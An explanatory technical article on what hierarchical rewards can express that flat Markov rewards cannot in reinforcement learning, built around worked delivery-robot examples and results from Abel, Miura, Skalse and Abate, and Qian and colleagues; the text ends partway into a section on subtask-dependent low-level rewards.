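# What hierarchical rewards can express that flat rewards cannot in reinforcement learning

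## Flat rewards, hierarchical rewards and what it means to express a task

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. The designer therefore uses the reward to tell the agent what to do. Ordinarily the reward is flat, meaning that it is a single number, $r(s,a)$, that depends only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$. Hierarchical rewards add levels. A designer may reward each subtask separately, write the reward as a set of small automata that call one another, or rank several rewards by priority. Some researchers claim that such structures can specify tasks that no flat reward can. Whether they are right depends on a few definitions, including what "specify" means.

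### The decision process, and a delivery robot

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for landing in $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions given the state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards,

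$$G=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

and the value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. For a policy that picks one definite action in each state, value obeys the Bellman equation

$$V^\pi(s)=r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s').$$

Most planning and learning algorithms in the field are ways of turning an equation of this type into an update rule.

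Suppose a robot is at a depot that holds two crates of food and two of medicine, with a shelter three moves away. This is a simplified version of Rescue World, one of the simulated domains that Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) used to train agents in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*. The state records where the robot is, what it carries, and how many crates of each kind the depot still holds. Putting a crate down at the shelter gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. A robot that wastes no steps picks up its first crate at step 0 and puts it down at step 4. Each further delivery takes eight steps, so it delivers at steps 4, 12, 20 and 28, for a return of $0.9^4+0.9^{12}+0.9^{20}+0.9^{28}\approx 1.11$.

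That sum does not depend on the order of the crates. The designer may want the robot to finish one kind of supply before starting on the other, which Qian and colleagues call persistence, but this reward does not encourage this behavior.

### Options and the semi-Markov decision process

"Deliver a crate of food" is a more natural unit for describing the robot's day than a single move. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, formalized such units as options, in the form most people still use. An option consists of a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a function $\beta(s)$ that gives the probability of stopping on arrival in state $s$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses the same definition. The robot can start "deliver food" whenever its hands are empty and the depot has food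 left. It then fetches a crate, carries it and puts it down, and the option stops once the crate is at the shelter.

An agent that chooses only among options, and lets each run to its end, makes its choices at irregular intervals. The process it then faces is a semi-Markov decision process, or SMDP, in which each choice leads to a next state $s'$ and also to a duration of $k$ steps. Sutton and colleagues state it as a theorem that any MDP together with any set of options on it forms an SMDP, though they admit that it follows more or less directly from the definitions. The Bellman equation for the best value of an option hardly changes:

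$$Q(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[R+\gamma^{k}\max_{o'}Q(s',o')\right],$$

where $R$ is the discounted reward that the agent collects while the option runs. "Deliver food" from the depot takes five steps and earns $0.9^4\approx 0.66$. From the shelter it takes eight steps and earns $0.9^7\approx 0.48$. Chain four deliveries together with the right powers of $\gamma$ and the total is 1.11 again.

In this calculation, the reward for an option is the flat reward added up while the option runs, so options do not by themselves introduce a hierarchical reward.

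Options do add memory. When the robot is at the depot, empty-handed, with both kinds of crate in stock, it picks up food under "deliver food" and medicine under "deliver medicine", even though the state is identical. Sutton and colleagues point out that even if the agent chooses options based only on the state, and each option chooses actions the same way, the resulting policy over primitive actions is usually not Markov. Much of the argument over hierarchical rewards is about whether only the policy may depend on the current option, or the reward may too.

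### Subtask rewards began as aids to learning

Rewards for subtasks predate options. In the early 1990s, Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* divided a maze into quarters, divided each quarter again in the same way, and gave each region a learning module called a manager. A manager commands the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal where it is. Under a rule called reward hiding, a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out the command, whether or not this helped the manager with its own goal. The command also becomes part of the sub-manager's state. The same move in the same square can therefore receive different rewards under different commands, so the reward already depends on the subtask. On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal system started out slower than ordinary Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each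 action in each state) but later learned the way to the goal much faster. Dayan and Hinton caution against reading too much into the learning curves, since they had made little effort to tune the learning parameters.

Sutton and colleagues mostly took the options as given, but also showed how to train one. The designer assigns a subgoal value to each state where the option may end. In their gridworld of four rooms, an option for leaving by a particular doorway gets 1 for ending there and 0 for ending anywhere else outside the room.

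MAXQ, first presented in 1998, includes a subtask's reward in its definition. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) defines a subtask as a test for when it is over, a set of actions or further subtasks that it may call, and a pseudo-reward for the states in which it can end. In his example, a taxi loses 1 per action, gains 20 for delivering its passenger and loses 10 for an illegal pick-up or put-down. The job splits into getting the passenger and delivering the passenger, and both subtasks call a shared routine for driving to a given spot. These calls need a stack, as in an ordinary programming language, and Dietterich suggests treating the stack's contents as part of the state. Each subtask learns what is best for its own goal, given the subtasks below it (recursive optimality), so the result can fall short of the best overall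 plan.

In all three systems, the lower-level rewards helped the agent learn, but an ordinary goal or reward at the top still defined the overall task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) borrows a distinction from earlier work by Sorg between rewards that define a task and rewards that serve as "bread crumbs", which make a task easier to learn. Feudal rewards and pseudo-rewards are mostly bread crumbs. The newer claim is about using hierarchical rewards to define the task, and their success in helping agents learn is not evidence for it.

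### Three different things called a hierarchical reward

Qian and colleagues split the reward by subtask. Their low-level reward $r_L(s,o,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ while carrying out option $o$, so it covers how the agent does a subtask. Their high-level reward $r_H(o^-,s,o)$ is the reward for starting option $o$ in state $s$ when the previous option was $o^-$, so it covers which subtask comes next. For the robot, $r_L$ could penalize entering a flooded passage only during "deliver medicine", including on the way out, when the robot carries nothing that would reveal its errand. $r_H$ could give extra reward for repeating the last kind of delivery. A flat reward is the special case in which $r_L$ does not depend on the option and $r_H$ is the sum of the flat rewards received while the option runs.

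A reward machine puts the structure somewhere else. It is a finite automaton that reads high-level events, such as "food delivered", and issues rewards as it moves from one internal state to another. A machine for the robot might have one internal state for "last delivery was food" and another for "last delivery was medicine". It becomes hierarchical when one automaton can call another and resume after the other finishes, so that "deliver a batch" calls "deliver one crate" as often as it needs. The levels here belong to the description of the reward, and the agent underneath need not have any options at all. (Parr and Russell's hierarchies of abstract machines, from the 1990s, look similar and do something different: those automata restrict what the agent may do, and they issue no rewards.)

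The remaining usage involves no subtasks. A lexicographic reward is a list of rewards in order of priority, where a lower reward only breaks ties in those above it. Each reward on the list can be flat. Suppose the robot's list has injuries to bystanders first and deliveries second. A policy with values $(0,\ 0.5)$ then ranks above one with values $(-0.01,\ 1.11)$, however many crates the second delivers.

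Qian and colleagues rightly distinguish their own construction from the other two. A proof about ranked rewards does not support claims about subtask rewards, which is easy to forget because both are called "hierarchical".

### What it means to express a task

To say that a reward cannot express a task, one needs an account of the task that does not already consist of a reward. Abel and colleagues get one by imagining a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob. Alice first settles what she wants. Only then does she look for a reward that would lead Bob to do it. In the simplest version, what she wants is a set of acceptable policies $\Pi_G$, and every other policy is bad. (They also consider partial orderings of policies and of trajectories.) A reward expresses the task in a given environment, starting from state $s_0$, if

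$$V^{\pi_g}(s_0) > V^{\pi_b}(s_0)\quad\text{for every good }\pi_g\text{ and every bad }\pi_b .$$

Abel and colleagues also use a stricter condition, which requires every good policy to be exactly optimal. Some tasks meet the looser condition but not this one. Suppose there are two states with two actions in each, and Alice accepts every policy except the one that chooses the second action in both states. If the three good policies are all optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the bad policy is optimal too. The looser condition can be met by giving the first action a higher reward in each state. Abel and Ho (2026) keep the looser condition when they restate the 2021 work in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. It better suits designers who want to separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones and don't care whether the acceptable ones tie.

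Whether a flat reward can express a given task can depend on what the state includes. Persistence depends on history, but a flat reward can express it here because the robot's state happens to include the depot's stock, which shows what has already been delivered. If one crate of food and two of medicine remain, the first delivery must have been food. The flat reward can then subtract 1 if the robot picks up medicine in that situation, and likewise with the kinds swapped. This lowers the return for switching too early by $0.9^8\approx 0.43$, while the two orderly sequences still return 1.11.

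Now suppose staff refill the depot, so that the count never changes and drops out of the state, and the designer wants strict alternation between food and medicine. Abel and colleagues compare deterministic policies that map states to actions. None of these policies alternates, because the robot is always in the same state at the depot and so always picks up the same kind of item. The class therefore contains no acceptable policy for a reward to favor. Policies that remember the last delivery can alternate, but no reward $r(s,a)$ makes alternating better than both delivering only food and delivering only medicine, because its return is a weighted average of theirs. A comparison that lets the hierarchical agent remember its last option, but not the flat agent, changes the policies as well as the reward, and one should check which change produced the result.

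The same reward can express a task in one environment and fail to express it in another. Suppose the robot should carry one crate of medicine round a flooded passage by the shortest dry route, and the designer gives a reward of 1 for delivery and subtracts 0.2 for stepping into the water. In one building, the wet route enters the water at step 2 and delivers at step 4, while the dry route delivers at step 6. The dry route has the higher return, 0.53 against 0.49. In another building, the wet route is the same but the only dry route delivers at step 10, so its return is just 0.35 and the robot does better by going through the water. Abel and colleagues define expression relative to one environment at a time, which lets the designer choose a new reward for each. Requiring a single reward to work in every environment is much more demanding. Even under the weaker requirement, they prove that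 for some pairs of environment and task, no flat reward expresses the task.

### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho borrow the distinction between syntax and meaning from linguistics. A reward function is syntax, and its meaning is the preference over policies that it induces, given a rule for adding up rewards into value. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. If the robot gets 2 per crate instead of 1, the numbers change but every comparison between policies stays the same, so the two reward functions have the same meaning.

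Reward shaping can change the rewards without changing the task they express. Suppose the designer gives the robot a small extra reward for each step towards the shelter, to speed up learning. Unless steps away carry a matching penalty, the robot may do best by shuffling back and forth. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged if and only if they take the form of a difference in potential between one state and the next.

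A hierarchical reward may be able to induce a preference that no flat reward induces. Separately, its form affects how easy it is to work with, for instance whether dynamic programming (computing values from Bellman equations) still applies, how well goals combine, or how long the description has to be. Abel and Ho roughly catalogue goal languages along these lines. They rate distributional reinforcement learning, which tracks the whole spread of possible returns, as equal to a flat reward in expressiveness and better for generalization. They rate lexicographic goals and temporal logic, which in their catalogue includes reward machines, as more expressive than a flat reward. Their paper is conceptual and the catalogue summarizes other people's results, so each rating depends on the assumptions behind it. For reward machines, the rating holds only if the state leaves out the machine's memory.

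The two questions can have opposite answers for the same task. Qian and colleagues report such a case in a simulated kitchen, where the agent has to chop vegetables in a preferred order. A flat reward can encode the order in principle, but the code is intricate and breaks easily, whereas a reward that can refer to "chop onion" as a unit is simple to write.

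## What a flat Markov reward can and cannot express

Researchers also call a flat reward a Markov reward. Abel and colleagues studied whether such rewards can express three kinds of task. The first is a set of acceptable policies. The second is a partial ordering of policies, with a few excellent ones, some tolerable ones and some to avoid at all costs, and the policies' values must respect that order. The third is an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, and the discounted return of each sequence must respect the order. An ordering of trajectories can express an instruction such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get halfway within twenty". They proved that each kind includes tasks that no flat reward can express.

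A flat Markov reward can express many tasks. If Alice has a single deterministic policy in mind, she can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the question of whether a reward can express such tasks rather trivial. The one limitation is that no reward can rank this policy above another that differs from it only in states the agent never reaches. One of Abel and colleagues' two counterexamples relies on this limitation and seems minor, but the other is more interesting.

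### Two lanes

Suppose the delivery robot shuttles between the depot and the shelter along a corridor with a north lane and a south lane. The state records only which end the robot is at. At each end it picks a lane, and the trip takes one step. The designer wants the robot to use the same lane in both directions, so that people can walk in the other, but does not mind which lane it uses.

There are four deterministic policies. Write (N,S) for the one that goes north from the depot and south from the shelter. The acceptable policies are (N,N) and (S,S). Whatever lanes it picks, the robot is at the depot on even steps and at the shelter on odd ones, so the policy that picks lane $i$ at the depot and lane $j$ at the shelter has value

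$$V(i,j)=\frac{r(\text{depot},i)+\gamma\, r(\text{shelter},j)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ this is about $5.26\,r(\text{depot},i)+4.74\,r(\text{shelter},j)$, one term for each end of the corridor. Therefore

$$V(N,N)+V(S,S)=V(N,S)+V(S,N),$$

because each side contains the same four terms. If both matching policies beat both mismatched ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of numbers works. If the designer pays 1 for the north lane at either end, (N,N) gets 10, the mismatched policies get 5.26 and 4.74, and (S,S), which she also wanted, gets 0. If she pays equally for the south lane, all four policies tie at 10.

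Abel and colleagues accept the two mismatched policies, but the problem is the same except that the lanes are renamed at one end. They use this example for all three kinds of task. Ranking the two acceptable policies above the two unacceptable ones already gives an ordering of policies, and the returns of the two-step trajectories obey the same identity.

A Markov reward can sometimes express the top policy in an ordering but not the whole ordering. Suppose the designer ranks (N,N) first, (S,S) second, and the mismatched policies last. A reward can make (N,N) the unique best policy, but the identity rules out the full ranking. Skalse and Abate think the whole ranking is what matters, because a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones it does find.

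All four policies are memoryless, and two of them accomplish the task, whereas no memoryless policy could alternate food and medicine. The designer needs a term that depends on both choices at once, but a flat reward only adds up a separate value for each choice.

Abel and colleagues explain a similar example differently in a December 2021 summary for general readers. An agent must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise, and they say that whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the agent was already going. That is true, and a reward that depended on the previous move could favor consistency. But both acceptable policies are again memoryless, and the obstacle is again that the reward has to score the move in each square separately. Including history is one way to supply the missing joint term, which is probably why the two explanations are easy to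 confuse.

### When actions change where the agent goes

The sum above assumes that the robot's choices don't affect where it goes next. Usually they do, but the impossibility still holds because of a fact that Abel and colleagues use in one of their proofs. If a policy is not optimal, there is always some state where changing only its action gives a policy at least as good from every starting point.

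Now suppose Alice accepts exactly two policies, which differ in two or more states. The reward must score both above every other policy, so at least one of them must be optimal. If the other is worse, changing its action in some state gives a policy that is at least as good. This new policy cannot be the optimal one, which is at least two changes away, so it is unacceptable. If the two accepted policies tie, both are optimal, and so is an unacceptable policy that takes some of its actions from one and some from the other. (If they differ in a state that one of them never visits, changing that policy's action there also produces an unacceptable policy with the same value.) In both cases the reward fails because an unacceptable policy scores at least as high as an acceptable one.

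Therefore, every finite environment with at least two states and two actions has a task that no flat reward expresses. Abel and colleagues claimed only that some environments do, and remarked that such examples "likely exist" whenever there is more than one state and more than one action. Abel and Ho restate the theorem informally for any finite environment. That is correct except in trivial cases. With a single state, for example, each policy is one action, and the designer can reward whichever actions she likes.

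The same reasoning shows that a Markov reward cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, another of Abel and colleagues' examples. Alice accepts four policies, one for each direction, and any two of them choose different actions in every square.

### Miura's condition

How can one tell in general which tasks are out of reach? Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Start by counting how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted:

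$$\rho^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi),\qquad V^\pi(s_0)=\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\rho^\pi(s,a).$$

Each policy is then a point in a space with one axis for every state-action pair. A reward defines a direction in that space, and a policy's value measures how far its point lies along that direction. Expressing a task means finding a hyperplane that separates all the good policies from all the bad ones.

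Miura's condition is that the convex hulls of the good points and of the bad points do not meet. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. In a plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. If the two hulls share a point, the value at that point is an average of good values and also an average of bad values, so the good values cannot all be higher than all the bad ones. If the hulls do not meet, there is a hyperplane between them by a standard theorem, and the direction perpendicular to it is the reward.

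Two coordinates are enough to describe a policy for the robot in the corridor: the discounted number of times it takes the south lane from the depot, and the discounted number of times it takes that lane from the shelter. Plotted this way, the four policies are the corners of a rectangle.

| Policy | South from depot | South from shelter | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| (N,N) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (S,N) | 5.26 | 0 | no |
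| (N,S) | 0 | 4.74 | no |
| (S,S) | 5.26 | 4.74 | yes |

The acceptable policies are at opposite corners, so the line between them crosses the line between the unacceptable ones, at (2.63, 2.37). Two different robots can have these expected counts. One tosses a coin on the first day and then always follows (N,N) or always follows (S,S). The other tosses a coin to choose between (N,S) and (S,N). Only the first robot ever keeps to one lane, but a flat reward gives both the same reward on average because their expected counts are identical.

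The designer could accept any of 15 non-empty sets of policies here. Only the two diagonal pairs fail Miura's test, which applies to the looser notion of expression. Under the stricter notion, the set must consist of all the combinations of some permitted actions at the depot with some permitted actions at the shelter. Nine of the 15 sets have that form. The four sets that contain three policies can be expressed under the looser notion but not under the stricter one.

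Miura also permits policies that the designer has not classified as good or bad, which makes the test easier to pass. (With several rewards and a minimum for each, Miura shows, one can capture any set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate ones such as the unreachable-state case.)

### Building the reward, or showing that there is none

A policy's value is a linear function of the rewards, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality. Abel and colleagues solve these inequalities with linear programming, a standard and efficient optimization method. The difficulty is the number of unacceptable policies, since even three actions and 20 states allow about 3.5 billion deterministic policies.

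The remedy is to consider only the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable one in a single state. The procedure computes $\rho^\pi$ for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy. It then searches for a reward table that gives all the acceptable policies the same value and puts every fringe policy below them by a margin $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest margin is positive, the table makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Otherwise, no flat reward does. A variant for the looser notion drops the requirement that acceptable policies have equal values.

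The fringe is enough for the same reason that two distant policies cannot be the only acceptable ones. Any unacceptable policy can be turned into the optimal one through a series of single changes, none of which makes it worse. Because the optimal policy is acceptable, the series must include a fringe policy. The starting policy is therefore no better than that fringe policy, which every acceptable policy beats.

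Each acceptable policy has at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbours, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The published proof omits the factor $|S|$, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. The running time is therefore polynomial in the combined size of the environment and Alice's list, though a list of acceptable policies can be enormous. Orderings of policies and of trajectories don't need a fringe, because the inequalities come directly from the ordering.

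The rewards must be able to take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues prove that if rewards can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether any such reward satisfies a given list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard, so the problem probably has no efficient method.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using the procedure to test whether a state representation is too poor for the task. A negative answer shows only that no reward on the given states and actions can express the task. A different representation of the same environment might still allow one.

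### How often random tasks fail

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, by default with four states, three actions and $\gamma=0.95$. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the procedure on each.

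In nearly every setting, rewards could not express every set of acceptable policies. The share they could express fell as the sets grew larger and, most strikingly, as the acceptable policies became more spread out. Often a reward could rank the acceptable policies above the rest without making all of them exactly optimal. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they sampled.

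Some of this is predictable without a simulation. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies, and each differs from 8 of the other 80 in exactly one state. The experiments use two acceptable policies by default. If Alice's two are chosen at random, they differ in at least two states 90% of the time, and the argument about single changes already shows that no Markov reward can express the task. Random sets do show that inexpressible tasks don't have to be carefully constructed. They are much weaker evidence about the tasks people want done, because designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, and the policies they accept will often be variations on one another.

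Abel and colleagues also checked that an agent can learn from a reward built this way. They used a textbook four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, Q-learning with the designed reward quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled slightly short of a perfect match with an acceptable policy, because that reward favours somewhat different behaviour. The speed is unsurprising because the designed reward had the acceptable policies built into it.

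### One reward for several environments, and risk

Alice may not know which environment Bob will face. If she has a finite list of candidates with the same states and actions, she can pool the inequalities from all of them and solve a single linear program. Abel and colleagues show that there may be no reward that works in every environment, even when each one separately has a suitable reward. Their example has two states and two actions. In one environment, the first action keeps the agent where it is and the second moves it to the other state. In the other environment, these effects are swapped. The proof, however, allows only rewards that depend on the state alone. With a reward $r(s,a)$ the conflict disappears, since Alice can reward the right action in each state, and the same rewards work in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for $r(s,a)$ but do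 not give one.

Skalse and Abate do show such a limit for what they call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "Always be able to get back to the start." In a known environment, the designer can list the states with no way back and penalize entering them, but the list differs between environments. Skalse and Abate prove that no single flat reward ranks policies correctly for such a task in every environment, unless the task's dependence on the environment makes no real difference to the ranking.

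The additive form of the return also limits how well a flat reward can express aversion to risk. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists would express this preference by applying an increasing concave function to the total, so that each further unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for $\gamma\ge0.5$, if two flat rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, their returns differ only by a change of scale and a constant. The concave function preserves the ranking but changes more than the scale and a constant, so no other flat reward can have the transformed total as its return. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, and $r(s,a)$ does not contain that information. The proof needs all conceivable trajectories,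 including ones that are impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state determines what the agent has earned so far, and a flat reward can then reproduce any transformation of the return.

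## The claim that rewards conditioned on subtasks express more

Qian and colleagues claim that a reward that refers to subtasks can express things that no flat reward $r(s,a)$ can. The corridor robot shows the idea's appeal. Its designer wanted it to use the same lane in both directions, and either lane was fine, but no flat reward ranked both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. Suppose the robot has two options, "north" and "south", each lasting one round trip from the depot. Let $r_L$ give 1 for each trip through the lane that matches the current option, and let $r_H$ give a small bonus for repeating the previous option. The robot then does best by always using the same lane, and the two lanes are equally good.

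### The reward design problem

The formal setting goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which separates what a designer wants from the reward the agent learns from. A fitness function $F$ represents what the designer wants by scoring the whole history of an agent adapting to an environment. For an animal, the counterpart is reproductive success. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness over some distribution of environments. Finding it is a search problem, and the answer need not resemble $F$.

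In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalized thirst. An agent that could plan perfectly from the start would not need the thirst penalty. So a reward function can lead to higher fitness because it is easier to learn from, without expressing anything new.

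Qian and colleagues restate the problem as a tuple $(M,\mathcal{R},\mathrm{Learn},F)$, where $M$ is an MDP without its reward, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, $\mathrm{Learn}$ is an algorithm that turns a reward into a policy, and $F$ scores the policy. The designer wants the reward whose policy scores highest, but can find out about $F$ only by scoring policies with it. This version is narrower than the original, which averages over environments and scores the agent's learning as well as the final result.

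It also uses a weaker criterion than Abel and colleagues, who require every acceptable policy to score above every unacceptable one. Here the learner only has to end up with one acceptable policy. In the corridor, a reward of 1 for the north lane at either end fails the stricter criterion because the acceptable policy (S,S) scores lowest. It meets the weaker one because the robot always goes north.

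### One reward for each level

The hierarchical version adds a finite set of options $O$ and replaces the single reward with a pair:

$$r_L: S\times O\times A\to\mathbb{R},\qquad r_H: O\times S\times O\to\mathbb{R}.$$

These are the low-level and high-level rewards from before, and $r_H(o^-,s,o)$ is the expected reward for running option $o$ from $s$ until it stops. At the start, $o^-$ is a dummy option that takes no time.

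The learner now produces two policies. $\pi_L(a\mid s,o)$ chooses actions, and for each option it maximizes $r_L$ up to the point where the option stops. $\pi_H(o\mid o^-,s)$ chooses options and maximizes $r_H$. The designer looks for

$$(r_H^*,r_L^*)=\arg\max_{(r_H,r_L)}F\big(\mathrm{Learn}(r_H,r_L)\big).$$

$r_H$ need not be the sum of $r_L$ over the option's run, so a designer can change which errands the robot prefers without changing how it carries them out. Qian and colleagues also prove that the lower level is still an MDP for each option and that the upper level is an SMDP.

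In the cases of interest, the environment already has a task reward, and each subtask has a pseudo-reward for completing it. The designer adds two rewards, $\tilde r_L$ and $\tilde r_H$, for doing the job in a particular way. At the lower level, the agent learns from the sum of the pseudo-reward and $\tilde r_L$. At the upper level, it learns from the sum of $\tilde r_H$ and the expected discounted task reward collected while the option runs.

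A designer who has only a flat reward $\tilde r(s,a)$ to add can still use this scheme by setting

$$\tilde r_L(s,o,a)=\tilde r(s,a),\qquad \tilde r_H(o^-,s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i\,\tilde r(s_{t+i},a_{t+i})\right],$$

where the option starts in $s$ at time $t$ and runs for $k$ steps. If a penalty of 0.2 for stepping into water falls on the third step of a delivery, it appears as 0.2 in $\tilde r_L$ and as $0.2\times0.9^2\approx0.16$ in $\tilde r_H$. The previous option $o^-$ makes no difference to either number.

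Every flat reward therefore has a counterpart among the pairs. Training on the two levels may still produce a different policy from training a flat agent, because each option's policy ignores what happens after the option stops. Showing that pairs express more requires a task that some pair expresses and no flat reward does, since rewards that look different can induce the same preferences. Qian and colleagues describe two kinds of such tasks.

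### When the next subtask depends on the last one

Their Property 1 is about choosing subtasks. Suppose the designer wants $o_2$ to follow $o_1$ and a different option, $o_2'$, to follow $o_1'$, and suppose $o_1$ and $o_1'$ both leave the agent in the same state $s^*$. Qian and colleagues choose a high-level reward with

$$r_H(o_1,s^*,o_2)>r_H(o_1,s^*,o)\quad\text{for every }o\neq o_2,$$

$$r_H(o_1',s^*,o_2')>r_H(o_1',s^*,o)\quad\text{for every }o\neq o_2'.$$

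The gaps must also exceed anything the agent could later gain by choosing differently at $s^*$. The designer can easily ensure this by picking large enough numbers.

Their one-sentence argument that a flat reward cannot do the same is that $\tilde r(s,a)$ depends only on the current state and action, so it is the same whether the agent reached $s^*$ through $o_1$ or through $o_1'$. But the claim is about behaviour, and an agent with a memory can behave differently in $s^*$ even if the reward there never varies.

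Let $U(o)$ be the highest expected return the agent can get from $s^*$ onwards if it runs $o$ next. Under a flat reward, $U(o)$ is the same after $o_1$ as after $o_1'$, because the same futures, with the same rewards, are possible from $s^*$ in both cases. The designer needs $U(o_2)>U(o_2')$ for $o_2$ to be strictly better after $o_1$, and $U(o_2')>U(o_2)$ for $o_2'$ to be strictly better after $o_1'$, but these can't both hold. At best the two values are equal, and then the behaviour she wants ties with behaviour she doesn't want.

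In this argument, the agent can remember its previous option. It can learn the same policies $\pi_H(o\mid o^-,s)$ with either kind of reward, so the difference comes from the reward and not from a richer class of policies.

This assumes that the agent has the same amount of time left in both cases. With a fixed deadline, a slow $o_1$ might leave too little time for one of the later options, and $U$ would then depend on the past.

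If the designer needs only one good policy, both ways of reaching $s^*$ must also be unavoidable. Suppose the depot opens with two crates of food and one of medicine on some days, and one of food and two of medicine on others, and the robot should finish one kind before starting the other. If one crate of each is left, the robot should next deliver whichever kind it has just delivered, which could be either. A flat reward for taking the scarcer kind first avoids this problem, even though it looks like a case of Property 1. The robot then delivers medicine, food, food on the first kind of day and food, medicine, medicine on the second. Both orders are acceptable, and neither passes through the ambiguous state.

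### Finishing one kind of supply first

A small change to the example makes the ambiguous state unavoidable. Each morning the robot starts at the shelter, holding a crate left over from the night before. The crate is equally likely to contain food or medicine. The depot has one crate of each kind. The state includes the robot's position, what it is carrying and what is left at the depot, but not what is already in the shelter.

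The robot has to put its crate down before it can do anything else useful. It is then at the shelter with empty hands and one crate of each kind left to fetch, whether it delivered food or medicine. The designer wants it to fetch the same kind of crate it has just delivered.

As before, each delivery earns 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and a round trip from the shelter takes eight steps. The robot therefore delivers at steps 0, 8 and 16, for a return of $1+0.9^8+0.9^{16}\approx1.62$ in any order. Now consider three ways of adding to this reward:

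- a flat bonus of 0.5 for picking up food while both kinds remain, which the robot can collect at step 4;
- a flat bonus of 0.5 for picking up either kind while both remain;
- a high-level bonus of 0.5 for starting the same kind of delivery as the last one while both kinds remain, which the robot can collect at step 1.

| Next after food | Next after medicine | Acceptable | Task reward only | Flat bonus for food | Flat bonus for either | Bonus in $r_H$ |
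|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | medicine | yes | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.94 | 2.07 |
| food | food | no | 1.62 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.84 |
| medicine | medicine | no | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 1.84 |
| medicine | food | no | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.94 | 1.62 |

With the flat bonus for food, the robot earns the most reward by always fetching food next, which is wrong on half the mornings. With the bonus for either kind, all four policies earn the same reward.

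No other flat reward does better. Write $V(x,y)$ for the value of fetching $x$ after food and $y$ after medicine. The two kinds of morning are equally likely and lead to the same state at the same time, so

$$V(\text{food},\text{medicine})=\tfrac12\big[V(\text{food},\text{food})+V(\text{medicine},\text{medicine})\big]$$

for every flat reward. An average cannot be higher than both of the numbers it averages. The high-level bonus escapes this because its size depends on the pair of deliveries and not on the second one alone.

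### When the right action depends on the subtask

Property 2 is about how the agent carries out a subtask. Qian and colleagues argue that a flat reward cannot represent a designer's requirement that depends on the current option, because $\tilde r(s,a)$ is the same for all options. The low-level reward $r_L(s,o,a)$ can differ between options.

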